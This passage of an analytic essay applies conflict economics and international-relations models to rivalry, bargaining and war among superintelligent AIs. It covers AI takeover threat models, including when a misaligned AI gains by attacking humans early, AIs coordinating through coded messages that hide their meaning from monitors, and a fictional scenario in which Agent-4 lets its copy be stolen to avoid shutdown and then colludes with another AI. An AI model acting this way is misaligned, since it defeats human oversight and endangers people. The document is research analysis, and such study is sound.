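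### Rivals, copies and successors

A small amount of kindness towards humans would give an AI no reason to tolerate another superintelligence, because a rival can grow while humans take up a nearly fixed amount of space and energy. If there were a 0.1% chance each year that somebody builds an AI able to challenge the leader, the chance of this happening at least once in 1,000 years would be 63%. An agent planning for millions of years would have strong reason to prevent it. It could do so without killing anyone, for example by controlling every chip factory and monitoring every large computer, and humans might still live comfortably.

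A weak rival that already exists may have something the leader cannot get by force. It might have hidden copies of itself, hold information that it would erase before capture, or be able to wreck equipment that the leader wants. If fighting would use up 2% of the leader's resources and the rival would settle for 1%, the leader does better by giving it the 1%. This benefits the leader only if the rival stays weak, so the leader would insist on inspecting the rival and limiting its growth. The leader might prefer to absorb the rival by building a joint successor that gives a small weight to the rival's goals. Once the leader had learned everything useful from the rival and found the hidden copies, it would have no self-interested reason to offer such terms.

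Whether copies of the leader count as rivals depends on the leader's goals. A paperclip maximiser doesn't care which copy makes the paperclips, so it can hand resources to its copies freely. But if an AI wants to maximise its own reward counter, each copy would want the same for its own counter and would compete with the others for hardware. Salib and Goldstein treat millions of copies as a single decision-maker if their goals are identical and they can coordinate.

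The leader's copies may not keep identical goals, because copies far apart would learn different things and errors could change what some of them want. A successor with a new design might not inherit the leader's goals at all, so the leader would face a version of the problem humans face in building AI. It could respond by improving itself slowly, or by having its copies inspect one another. Even rare failures would matter if there were many copies. If one copy in a million acquired different goals, an AI with ten million copies would have ten rivals on average, each starting out as capable as any other copy.

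## How near-equal AIs deter one another

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, either by "secret machination" or by joining with others who face the same danger. Nobody is strong enough to feel safe, and he thought the fear of a violent death would lead people to accept rules that bind everyone. But he thought equality could also lead to war, because people with equal abilities have equal hopes of getting what they want. Two people who want the same thing become enemies, and each has reason to strike first.

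Hobbes also thought that small groups invite attack, because a small addition to one side is enough to give it victory. He held that people who break their agreements cannot count on allies, and that nobody survives for long without them. He still doubted that mutual fear would make people keep their agreements, and concluded that they need a sovereign powerful enough to punish them all. The claim that near-equal AIs deter one another assumes that they can do so without a sovereign.

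Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter on how to fit AIs into existing civilisation, presents a hopeful version of the claim. Its proposed framework resembles Omohundro's ecology of AIs that police each other. Each small player also has an interest in upholding the rules because it relies on the work of the others. One of the chapter's models is the United States Constitution, which deliberately set institutions against each other. But AIs, unlike a court and a parliament, could perhaps delete one another. The chapter also warns that an actor who expects a rival to take over the world soon has reason to destroy that rival first, even if the takeover is impossible.

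### What numbers do to an attacker's chances

The simple contest success function used earlier is one case of a more general formula, which the economist Gordon Tullock devised and which Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares with an alternative. A side with strength s wins against a strength of r with probability

s^m/(s^m + r^m).

The exponent m measures how decisive an advantage in strength is, and it is 1 in the simple version. A side twice as strong as its opponent wins 59% of the time if m is 0.5, 67% if m is 1 and 80% if m is 2. As m rises without limit, the stronger side's chance of winning approaches 100%. Two equally strong sides each have a 50% chance, whatever m is.

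The table gives an AI's chance of success in a fight against several others of its own strength, if they pool their forces.

| Opponents fighting together | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

With the break-even probability of 0.29 from the earlier starting case, an AI would attack a single equal. It would not attack four equals that fight together, provided that m is at least 1. If m is 0.5, it would still attack all four, and deterring it would take seven defenders.

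This comparison assumes that the value of winning, relative to peace, stays the same however many rivals there are. If five equal AIs share a fixed stock of resources and the winner takes all of it, victory is worth five times as much as peace. If failure is worth nothing, the break-even probability is then 0.2, which is also the attacker's chance of winning at m = 1. With ten AIs, both figures fall to 0.1. Adding rivals lowers the attacker's chance of winning but raises the prize in proportion, so the attacker still breaks even on average. The number of rivals alone deters this kind of attack only if m is above 1. Otherwise, deterrence requires something else, such as the destruction that fighting causes or an aversion to risk.

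The defenders also have to act as an alliance. If all five AIs fought separately, each would have a 0.2 chance of winning at any value of m. At m = 2, the attacker's chance falls from 0.2 to 0.06 only because the other four combine their strength.

### Why the others might stay out

When one AI attacks another, a bystander may prefer to let others do the fighting. Suppose there are five equal AIs and m is 1. Each of the three bystanders has 10, expects to be left with 2 if the attacker wins, and would use up 1 by joining the defence. The first to join lowers the attacker's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.33. This is worth a sixth of 8, or about 1.3, which is more than the 1 it uses up, so it joins. A second would lower the chance only from 0.33 to 0.25, which is worth about 0.7, so the other two stay out. The attacker still has a 0.33 chance of winning, which is above the 0.29 threshold for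 attacking, so it should attack.

All three bystanders would do better if they could promise in advance to join. The attacker would then have only a 0.2 chance of winning and would hold back, so none of them would have to use any resources. But the promise is hard to believe, because each would want to break it once an attack began. Free-riding matters less when strength is more decisive. At m = 2, a single bystander joining the victim is enough to cut the attacker's chance to 0.2.

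Defenders might also recover what they spend by seizing the attacker's resources. If four victorious defenders divided the attacker's 10 units equally, the last bystander to join would expect to receive 2 units, twice what it spent. However, such rewards would also give AIs a reason to accuse an innocent neighbour.

An attacker can take the others one at a time if they are slow to notice it. If it absorbs its first victim before anyone reacts, it has a strength of 2 against the remaining 3. Its chance of beating them is then 0.4 if m is 1 and 0.31 if m is 2, so even a united defence comes too late to deter it. Fast AIs might exploit a delay of hours, especially if they could put captured computers to work immediately.

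The defenders must also know whom to punish. An AI could attack through someone else's machines or leave evidence that points to a rival. If the others fail to identify the attacker, it fights only its victim and has an even chance of winning. To bring its overall chance below 0.29, the other AIs must identify it correctly at least 71% of the time if m is 1, and 49% if m is 2. These figures leave out the harm from punishing the wrong AI, which might start a second war.

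Two AIs could plan an attack in coded messages even if humans read every word. Foresight Institute describes an experiment by de Witt and colleagues in which an AI had bad inside news about Microsoft that it was not allowed to disclose, though it could talk about the weather. When asked about investing in the company, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. A second AI worked out the hidden warning and changed its investment advice. This also suggests that a monitoring AI could sometimes decode such messages, at least if the plotters had not agreed on a secret key.

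Better inspection would make collective defence easier. *Welcome New Players* suggests that developers could test their models on their own computers and share only the results, using cryptography to keep the models private. Rivals could then check compliance with common rules without learning how to copy or attack each other's systems. The chapter says this is still far too expensive on a large scale. The tests would also catch only the dangers that someone had thought to test for.

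### Whether the balance can last

Near-equal AIs that cannot rely on an alliance have to arm themselves, and in the ratio version of the contest they always will. Suppose two AIs have no weapons and split a prize equally. If either acquires any force at all, its chance of taking everything rises from 50% to 100%, so Hirshleifer concludes that unarmed peace is never an equilibrium. With a prize of 100 and m = 1, each AI would spend 25 on arms. Their chances would still be even, but each would be left with 25 instead of 50. At m = 2, each would spend 50 and gain nothing. With five AIs and m = 1, each would spend 16, for a total of 80% of the prize.

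This spending need not lead to war. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) point out in *Economics of Conflict* that arms can serve as a deterrent and a bargaining tool without any fighting. Parity might therefore keep the peace while still wasting much of what the AIs could have produced.

Hirshleifer's alternative is to make success depend on the difference in strength:

1/(1 + e^(k(r − s))).

Here k determines how much each extra unit of strength matters. He expects this version to fit conflicts where the losing side has places to hide, information is poor, or the victor becomes tired or distracted. An AI with hidden copies or offline backups might fit too, since it would keep some chance of success even when defenceless. Unarmed peace then becomes possible. In his example, with k = 0.04 and a prize of 100, neither side gains by arming and each keeps 50, but with any larger prize each side would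 gain by starting to arm.

The choice between the two versions also changes how a take-off affects near-equals. In the difference version, if one AI has a strength of 110 and another 100, the stronger wins 60% of the time when k is 0.04. If both then become ten times as strong, the difference grows from 10 to 100 and the stronger wins 98% of the time. In the ratio version, its chance of winning stays the same because it is still 10% stronger. The difference version also implies that an extra unit of strength raises an AI's chance of winning most when the two sides are equal. Hirshleifer thinks this fits military experience, in which a force gains a great deal by going from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger.

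In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) considers whether a balance can survive when the winners use captured resources in later fights. He defines anarchy as a system in which participants seize and defend resources with no authority above them. He finds that anarchy can be orderly, but that it lasts only if returns to fighting diminish strongly and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive. If these conditions fail, anarchy gives way to disorder or to a hierarchy.

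In the ratio formula, the condition on fighting is that m must be below 1. Suppose two AIs always devote the same share of their resources to fighting, and their resources after each round are in proportion to their chances of winning. If one starts with x times as much as the other, it has x^m times as much after one round. With m = 0.5, a 10% lead shrinks to 5% after one round and 0.3% after five. With m = 2, it grows to 21% after one round, and after five the leader has 21 times as much as its rival. With m = 1, the lead stays the same.

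A low m, which means weapons are less decisive, therefore preserves a balance between two rivals but weakens the alliance that is supposed to deter an attacker. At m = 0.5, one AI fighting four others has a one-in-three chance of winning. At m = 2, its chance falls to 6%, which makes the alliance a stronger deterrent, but if the alliance fails to form, a small lead soon becomes overwhelming.

Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, likewise describes Hirshleifer's anarchy as collapsing when decisiveness is above 1. But Hirshleifer treats each side as a single actor. Hausken finds that if the sides are groups whose members each leave the fighting to the others, anarchy can survive even when fighting is highly decisive. It is less stable when decisiveness is higher or the groups are equal in size. The number of groups that can coexist falls as fighting becomes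 more decisive and rises as fighting takes more resources.

The difference matters for AI because people in a company or state may shirk, while an AI made up of many copies with the same goal may not have this problem. Better internal cooperation would then make the balance between AIs less stable, since each could put its full strength into a fight. AIs whose copies had begun to disagree would be more like the groups in Hausken's model.

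### When allies turn on one another

AIs that can unite against an attacker can also unite against a peaceful neighbour. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2008) models when agents would do this. In the model, any coalition with more than half of the total power can permanently remove everyone else. The survivors may then do the same to one another, and nobody can make a binding promise not to. Each agent wants above all to survive, and then to have as large a share of the remaining power as possible.

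If three AIs, A, B and C, have powers of 3, 4 and 5, any two of them could remove the third. But if A and B removed C, B would have more than half of the remaining power and could then remove A. A can foresee this, so it refuses to join. In every other pair, the weaker member would refuse for the same reason. All three therefore survive, although none trusts the others and no rule protects them.

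If a fourth AI with a power of 10 appears, it is at least twice as strong as any of the others but has less than half of the total power of 22. The original three have a combined power of 12, and they can safely remove the newcomer because they know they can coexist afterwards. The newcomer cannot save itself by recruiting one of them, because it could then remove its new ally. If its power were 13, it would have more than half of the total and could remove all the others. In this model, a leader is safe from its rivals only once it is stronger than all of them combined.

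Three AIs with exactly equal power are less stable than three with powers of 3, 4 and 5. If each has a power of 1, two of them can remove the third and be safe afterwards, because each then has exactly half of the power and neither can remove the other.

When the members are nearly but not exactly equal, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin find that only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on are stable. Consider four AIs with powers of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03:

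- Two of them could not live together, because the slightly stronger one would have more than half of the power.
- Three of them could, because the weaker member of any pair would refuse to remove the third.
- Any three can therefore remove the fourth without fearing each other, so the group of four is unstable.

The three weakest AIs gain the most by removing the strongest, because this leaves each of them with the largest possible share. An AI in such a group therefore has reason not to pull slightly ahead.

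A stable trio has enough power to take over a group of five, and the three strongest have just enough in a group of six. In a group of seven, no trio has a majority. A coalition of four, five or six would have a majority but would then shrink to three, so the members who expect to be removed refuse to join, and the group of seven is stable. In general, if k is a stable size, the next is 2k + 1.

With exactly equal powers, the stable sizes are instead 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Four is stable because if three AIs removed the fourth, two of them would then remove the third. A 1% difference in power can therefore determine whether a group of four is stable, so the claim that near-equals restrain each other cannot be true for every group size.

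The exact numbers depend on the assumption that the side with more power always wins, which corresponds to an unlimited m in the contest formula. If luck plays a part, the weaker ally has less to fear. Suppose an AI with a power of 3 joins one with a power of 4 to fight one with a power of 5, and then fights its ally for everything. At m = 1, it has a 25% chance of winning both fights, equal to its share of the total power, so on average it loses only what the fighting destroys. At m = 5, its chance falls to 16%. Distrust between the allies therefore protects their target best when the stronger side is sure to win.

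This protection also depends on the allies being unable to make binding promises. If 3 and 4 could inspect each other's code, or merge into a joint successor that served both their goals, 3 would no longer need to fear being next, and the two could remove 5 and share what it had. Technology that helps AIs keep promises would strengthen aggressive alliances as well as defensive ones, and an aggressive alliance could exclude humans as easily as a rival AI.

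### Parity and war between states

States have long had no authority above them, so their history offers some evidence on whether near-equals restrain each other. Balance-of-power theorists expect parity to prevent war because neither side can count on an easy victory. Others expect peace when one side is much stronger, because the weaker side won't risk a fight and the stronger gets most of what it wants without one.

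The data do not clearly favour either view. *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War* (Singer, Bremer and Stuckey, 1972) compared how evenly power was spread among the major powers with how much war they fought, in five-year periods from 1820 to 1965. An even spread was associated with less war in the nineteenth century and more war in the twentieth.

In *The War Ledger* (1980), A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler studied pairs of leading powers from 1860 onwards. They divided the period into stretches of about 20 years, which gave 20 cases.

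| Relative power of the pair | Cases | Cases that ended in war |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, neither overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, one overtaking the other | 10 | 5 |

In these cases, the danger of war came from a shift in power between near-equals, and parity alone did not lead to war. But there are very few cases, and they are not independent, since one world war can account for several of them.

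Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992) used a much larger sample, about 200,000 observations covering every pair of states in each year from 1816 to 1965, to find what predicted the outbreak of war. Pairs were less likely to go to war if one state had more than ten times the other's capabilities, which counts against the claim that parity brings peace. However, sharing a border and not being allied both mattered more than relative power, and the whole sample included fewer than a hundred outbreaks of war.

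Peace between a strong and a weak state may also just mean that the weak one gave in. Hirshleifer's difference model has an example of such submission, though the two sides differ in how much they value the prize, not in strength. One side values the prize at 400, spends about 66 on the contest and expects to get 93% of the prize. The other values it at 100, spends nothing and expects 7%. A data set that only counts wars would record this as peace. A weak AI in the same position would avoid a fight, but most of what it wanted would go to its rival.

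Robert Powell's *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996) offers a way to reconcile the conflicting findings. It argues that the risk of war depends on whether each state's benefits match its power. Suppose a state has a share q of whatever is in dispute, would win all of it in a war with probability p, and would lose c from fighting. It prefers war if p − c is greater than q, so its break-even probability of winning is q + c.

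| Chance of winning (p) | Current share (q) | Expected value of war if c = 0.1 | Prefers war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Yes |

The states are equal in the first two rows and unequal in the next two, and there is peace only in the first and third. Researchers who measure power but not benefits could therefore find that parity causes war in one century and prevents it in the next. Powell derived his conclusion from a mathematical model, and it is hard to test because nobody has a good measure of how much states benefit from the existing order. The dissatisfied state might also get a larger share by bargaining instead of fighting.

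By Powell's argument, parity would not prevent conflict between an AI that owns a great deal and a newly built AI that is equally capable but owns nothing. This situation could be common, because an AI's abilities may grow much faster than its legal property. A soft take-off would give courts, markets and governments more time to adjust who owns what, but only if they were willing to let AIs own anything.

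Like AIs, states have no sovereign above them and can form alliances, but the differences weaken the comparison. A defeated state usually survives in some form and may recover, while the victor could delete a defeated AI and all its copies. Scholars measure a state's power using indicators such as steel output, population and army size, which change slowly and are hard to hide. An AI's strength might double within months and depend on software that no rival has seen. Distance and terrain also slow an invasion much more than they slow an attack over a network. Finally, most of the data on states predate large nuclear arsenals, which can make even a successful attack ruinous.

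The historical record is therefore most relevant to a soft take-off in which AIs depend on factories, territory and armies. The nearest parallel to a hard take-off would be the ten cases in which one great power was overtaking another, half of which ended in war. But those shifts took decades, which gave both sides time to arm and look for allies.

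## Why AIs may fight although a bargain would serve them better

An AI dissatisfied with its share can demand a larger one instead of fighting for it. Fighting destroys part of what the two sides could have divided, so some settlement should be better for both than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what stops rational states from reaching such a settlement.

In his example, two players can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. If they go to war instead, it costs each of them $20, and each has an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is then worth $30 on average to each player, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

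A bargain also exists when the sides are unequal. Suppose one side would win a war with probability p, and fighting would lose that side a and its rival b, both measured as shares of the prize. Both sides then do at least as well from peace if the first side gets a share between p − a and p + b. This range is a + b wide, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement. If fighting would lose each side 10% of the prize, an AI with a 90% chance of winning should still accept 85% in peace. The break-even formula treats the value of peace as fixed, but a rival can raise that value by making concessions until attacking is no longer worthwhile.

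Some prizes, such as sole control of a strategic site, cannot be divided. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that a war over such a prize is a lottery that destroys part of the prize, so both sides would do better to hold a lottery with the same odds and not fight. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on cooperation among AIs gives the example of two countries that let a war simulator they both trust decide who gets a disputed territory. But the loser could ignore the result and fight anyway. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves people the expense of a court case only if it is binding.

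Fearon's two main explanations for war are that the sides have private information they cannot credibly share, and that they cannot trust each other to keep a bargain.

### Hidden strength

If both sides are sure they will win, they will not settle. In the $100 example, each would value war at $80, and no split gives both that much. Fearon argues that rational agents with the same information should agree on the odds, so a disagreement must come from something only one of them knows. They could share this information, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms.

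In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50% chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew more about its own reformed army. But Russia would not have believed Japan if it had merely claimed to be strong, and revealing how it planned to win would have helped Russia prepare. Russia made no real concessions, and Japan went to war.

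AIs could face the same difficulty. If an AI reveals a flaw in a rival's systems to prove that it can break in, the rival can repair the flaw. If the AI keeps the flaw secret, the rival cannot tell whether the threat is a bluff.

A side can also risk war knowingly. Suppose an AI thinks its rival is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of winning, and each side would lose 10% of the prize by fighting. A weak rival would accept 10% of the prize, but a strong one would demand 50%. If the AI offers 50%, it is sure of peace and keeps the other 50%. If it offers 10%, it keeps 90% when the rival is weak, but when the rival is strong it has to fight and can expect only 30%. The low offer gives it 60% on average, so the AI makes that offer and accepts an even chance of war.

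*War Is in the Error Term*, a response to Fearon, argues that his conditions for war, such as private information, are necessary but not sufficient. It compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin landed heads.

Powell thinks hidden information explains why some wars start better than it explains why they last. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time both sides usually know each other's strength well. Learning more about an opponent can even lead to war. In Powell's account of 1939, Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more confident that it could not accept Hitler's demands. AIs that could inspect each other thoroughly might disagree less about each side's chances in a war, but they could still have reason to fight.

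### Promises that one side will later break

Fearon describes two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. The prospect of future dealings does not deter betrayal, because a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate.

Suppose an AI has a 70% chance of beating an equal if it strikes first and a 30% chance if the other does, and that each side would lose 10% of the prize by fighting. A surprise attack would give either side 60% of the prize on average, so each would need at least that much to hold back, and no division gives both 60%. If each side would lose 25% by fighting, each would need only 45%, and an equal split could last. Fearon doubts that an advantage this extreme has often caused wars by itself. In July 1914, European leaders believed strongly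 in striking first, but they had previously lived in peace with the same weapons. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the range of workable bargains and make other disputes harder to settle.

A coming shift in power can prevent a bargain even if surprise gives no advantage. Powell's models have no fixed end, but two periods are enough to show the reasoning. Each period has a prize worth 1, and the winner of a war takes every prize from then on. The declining side has a 0.8 chance of winning a war in the first period and a 0.5 chance in the second. A war in either period would reduce its payoff by c.

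If the declining side attacks now, it expects 0.8 of both prizes minus c, or 1.6 − c. If it waits, its rival can give it at most the whole first-period prize, worth 1. The rival will be stronger in the second period and, if it can dictate terms, will offer only what the declining side could get by fighting then, which is 0.5 − c. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.5 − c, so the declining side attacks.

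If an AI's chance of winning falls only to 0.7, waiting can be worth 1.7 − c to it, and its rival can offer enough to prevent a fight. Below 0.6, no offer would be enough.

The two sides fight because they cannot enforce a bargain that would leave both better off. Suppose they divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. If the declining side attacks now, it gets 1.5 and its rival gets 0.3. Both would do better if the declining side received the whole first prize and 0.6 of the second, for a total of 1.6, and its rival received the remaining 0.4. But in the second period, the rival would need to hand over only 0.4 to prevent a war. The declining side foresees this, expects only 1.4 from waiting, and attacks.

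If the declining side could dictate the final terms instead, it could get 0.6, since its rival would prefer the remaining 0.4 to a war. War is certain, whoever dictates the terms, only if the two sides' combined losses from fighting are below 0.1, so a less destructive war is harder to prevent.

Under Powell's general condition, war follows when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. If both sides are very patient and war destroys a fixed share d of every prize, war is certain when one side's chance of winning falls by more than d/(1 − d). This threshold is about 0.05 if war destroys 5% and 0.25 if it destroys 20%. If war destroys half or more, no fall is large enough to guarantee war.

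Concessions can shift power. A state that gives up a mountain pass is weaker in the next negotiation and may have to give up more. Fearon found in a later model that this need not lead to war if each small concession changes the balance only slightly. Powell shows that a sudden shift in power can cause war, though the shift has to be fairly large if war destroys a fixed share of the prize. An AI could perhaps hand over computer chips a few at a time, but handing over a copy of its best model might change the balance all at once.

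AIs may also fight because staying armed to keep the peace takes too many resources. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the indefinite expense of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. In the earlier arms example, arming left two equal AIs with 25 each out of a prize of 100. If the prize is available every round and the winner of a war no longer has to arm, an even chance of victory is worth 50 a round. A patient AI would fight unless the war destroyed more than it could save by ending the need to arm. An agreement to disarm would be better for both, but each would have to trust the other to keep it.

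### How a fast take-off encourages preventive attack

A rising side can secure peace only with what it can hand over before it becomes strong. Suppose there is a prize every year, and each is worth 95% as much as the one before. A declining side with a 0.8 chance of winning can attack now, or it can take all of this year's prize and attack next year. Waiting gains it 0.2 of a prize, because attacking now would win only 0.8 of this year's prize on average. But if its chance of winning is lower next year, it can expect a smaller share of all later prizes, which together are worth 19 times this year's. If the rival dictates terms, waiting is better only if the chance of winning falls by no more than about 0.01 in the first year.

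In a hard take-off, the declining AI's chance of winning a war might fall from 0.8 to almost nothing within weeks, leaving the rising AI hardly any time to compensate it. A soft take-off could still lead to war. A fall of 0.3 spread evenly over ten years is 0.03 a year, three times the limit in the example. If each year had only 80% of the weight of the year before, the limit would be 0.05, and the declining side could wait. A slow shift is therefore more likely to provoke very patient AIs than impatient states, unless the war would destroy a great deal.

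The same reasoning applies to governments that build AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it improved military capability in a sudden leap, since rivals could keep up with gradual gains. But a state that expects such a leap has reason to attack its rival's data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. Katzke and Futerman think a state can avoid being attacked only if its rivals do not understand the stakes, do not know about the project or believe they can win the race themselves. A close race might therefore delay an attack, because a state that still hopes to win has more to gain by waiting.

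An expected shift in power does not always lead to war. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, even though both rivals went on to build large arsenals.

### Whether rival maximisers must fight to the end

Some people argue that AIs with unbounded goals could never settle their differences. A paperclip maximiser and a pencil maximiser both want all the matter in the universe, so each is a threat to the other's existence. Even two versions of the same AI are enemies if an update changed the colour of the paperclips it wants. On this view, the AIs will fight until only one is left, and any alliance against humans will collapse once an ally sees an advantage in striking first.

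The argument also predicts that many AIs will attack early. Suppose an AI must overpower humans and then defeat all the other AIs, with every AI equally likely to win that second fight. Its overall chance is its chance against humans divided by the number of AIs. If its chance against humans doubles every year while the number of AIs grows by half, its overall chance rises by a third each year, so it should wait. If its chance against humans grows by half while the number of AIs doubles, its overall chance falls by a quarter each year, so it should attack at once, even if its chance is only 1%. Weak AIs that improve slowly would be the most desperate, and their failed attacks might warn humans.

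An AI that wants the whole universe may still get more by bargaining than by fighting. A paperclip maximiser values half of the universe as much as a 50% chance of getting all of it, so with even odds of winning, it would prefer the half to a fight that destroyed any resources. Two maximisers could divide the universe in proportion to their strength, or make something that both value. If they wanted paperclips of different colours, and each counted a two-coloured paperclip as 80% as good as one in its own colour, making only two-coloured paperclips would be worth 80% of the universe to each, compared with 50% for an equal division.

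Even when two maximisers could agree on a division, each would still want the other's share if it could later take it. An AI about to be replaced is an extreme case of declining power. If it has a 5% chance of seizing control now and none after its replacement, it would rather have a guaranteed 6% of what it wants than try. But whoever made that guarantee would have to make it binding on the AI's successor too.

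### Making a promise binding

Two AIs can make betrayal unattractive by depending on each other. If one controls the chips and the other has the best algorithms, destroying the partner would also destroy something the attacker needs. This works only while neither can replace what the other provides.

AIs might also read each other's code. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda points to program equilibrium, a concept Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Each player chooses a program to play for it, and each program can read the other before it moves. Suppose a program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two such programs cooperate and get 3 each. A player that switched to a program that always defects would get only 1, because the programs would no longer match and the other would defect too.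 Cooperation is therefore stable even in a single round, where defection can't be punished later.

A rising AI could use this method to bind its future self. In the two-period example, it might show its rival a program that will hand over 0.6 of the second prize. A rival that expects 0.6 from an honest program and 0.4 from a deceptive one should accept the deal if it is at least 50% sure that the program is honest and will still be running in the second period.

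An AI might find it hard to be confident that another AI will keep a promise. The other AI could show one program and run another, or keep a hidden copy that had made no promise. Today's AI systems consist largely of learned numbers whose effects even their developers cannot fully predict, so reading those numbers would not reveal an AI's commitments as clearly as a contract would. Cooperating only with AIs that run an identical program is also fragile, because two AIs built by different companies would treat each other as enemies even if both were willing to cooperate.

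AIs that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and one can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. An AI might similarly commit itself to fight unless it receives 80% of the prize. If its rival has already made the same commitment, they must fight. The agenda calls the rush to commit first a commitment race. Mutual inspection could help an AI detect a rival's commitment before it is complete, but it also lets the AI show the rival its own commitment.

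Merging could spare AIs from having to trust each other. They would build a joint successor that gave each AI's goals an agreed weight, and then hand their resources over to it. The successor would have no separate partner to betray. But each AI would need to know that the successor had the agreed goals and that the other had not tampered with it. If all the most powerful AIs merged, they would turn a multipolar world into a unipolar one without a war.

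Finally, the AIs could build a separate agent to enforce their bargain, like the sheriff that Fearon's gunslingers lack. This agent would have to be stronger than any party that might break the agreement, so building it could also make the world unipolar.

### Three rival AIs in a scenario

A fictional scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), uses several of these methods. It is set in 2027 and begins with an American company one month ahead of two domestic rivals. The company's AI, Agent-4, has goals that conflict with those of its makers. It expects them to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. China's leading AI, Deep-1, also has goals of its own and agrees to cooperate with the copy.

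Agent-4 and Deep-1 (later renamed Deep-2) bind themselves together through something like a corporate merger. They run hundreds of thousands of intertwined copies throughout the Chinese project, and Agent-4's algorithms make Deep-1 much more capable. Each would betray the other if it could seize power alone, but neither can.

By December, Deep-2 and Agent-4 have gained influence over the weapons of several countries and are preparing biological weapons. They had put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. They also expect to lose their edge as Elara-3, an AI loyal to the United States, improves with far more computing power. They offer Elara-3 a deal in which Deep-2 would get 50% of space, Agent-4 would get 25%, and Elara-3 would get 25% and the Earth on behalf of the United States and its allies.

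The weaker side thus gets three quarters of space. In the scenario, this is because Elara-3 wants to avoid risk and the deaths a war would cause, while the other two hardly care about either. In Fearon's terms, a side with a 90% chance of winning accepts 25% only if the war would be as bad for it as losing another 65% of the prize. This calculation assumes that the 10% chance of takeover is the chance of winning a war, and it leaves out the value of the Earth. It still shows how an agent that cares about the damage can end up with much less than its strength would suggest.

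The AIs then design Consensus-1, a more powerful AI that will enforce both a public arms control treaty and the secret division of space. It must run on most of the world's AI chips, and making enough chips that can run only Consensus-1 takes nearly a year. Until then, governments shut down about 90% of the computing power used for AI and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. Inspectors look for hidden data centres and weapons laboratories. These measures address the cause of war that Powell identified, because Elara-3 cannot use this time to become overwhelmingly strong. The economy suffers badly, and the treaty could collapse at any time.

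In the scenario, Consensus-1 keeps the bargain, although its makers are never entirely sure they gave it the right goals. The goals of three AIs survive, but one enforcer holds decisive power. Most governments do not know about the deal over space, so a peace that satisfies AIs may not be one humans would have chosen.

The scenario shows how such a bargain might work but gives no evidence that one is likely. Its author says a breakdown followed by world war is also plausible, and that he let the deal hold partly because this was easier to model. He tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it served many nations, but ran into problems with both. He does not know whether the problems reflect how the world works or his own lack of imagination. Kokotajlo, who helped shape the scenario, finds the sequence of upheaval and treaty a little too fast and too optimistic, though similar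 things often happen in the group's role-playing exercises.

### Threats to sabotage a rival's project

States might also try to prevent a shift in power by threatening to sabotage any project that could cause one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a rival's superintelligence would endanger a state whether or not the rival kept control of it, so states will disable such projects before they are complete. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

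A state could spy on a project, then secretly corrupt its training data or damage its chips. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's power and cooling, and finally bomb it or threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues consider defence impractical because data centres above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles, while underground ones could take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal insiders.

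The threat of sabotage is meant to preserve parity by keeping anyone from getting far enough ahead to win. But sabotage may be a weak punishment. In the earlier starting case, where peace is worth 10, failure 2 and victory 30, the break-even probability was 0.29. To make racing unattractive, sabotage would have to stop at least 71% of attempts. A state that lost only a data centre might be left with 8 instead of 2. Its break-even probability would then fall to 2/22, or 0.09, and sabotage would have to stop at least 91% of attempts. Threatening other targets would make failure worse for the racing state but also make a wider war more likely.

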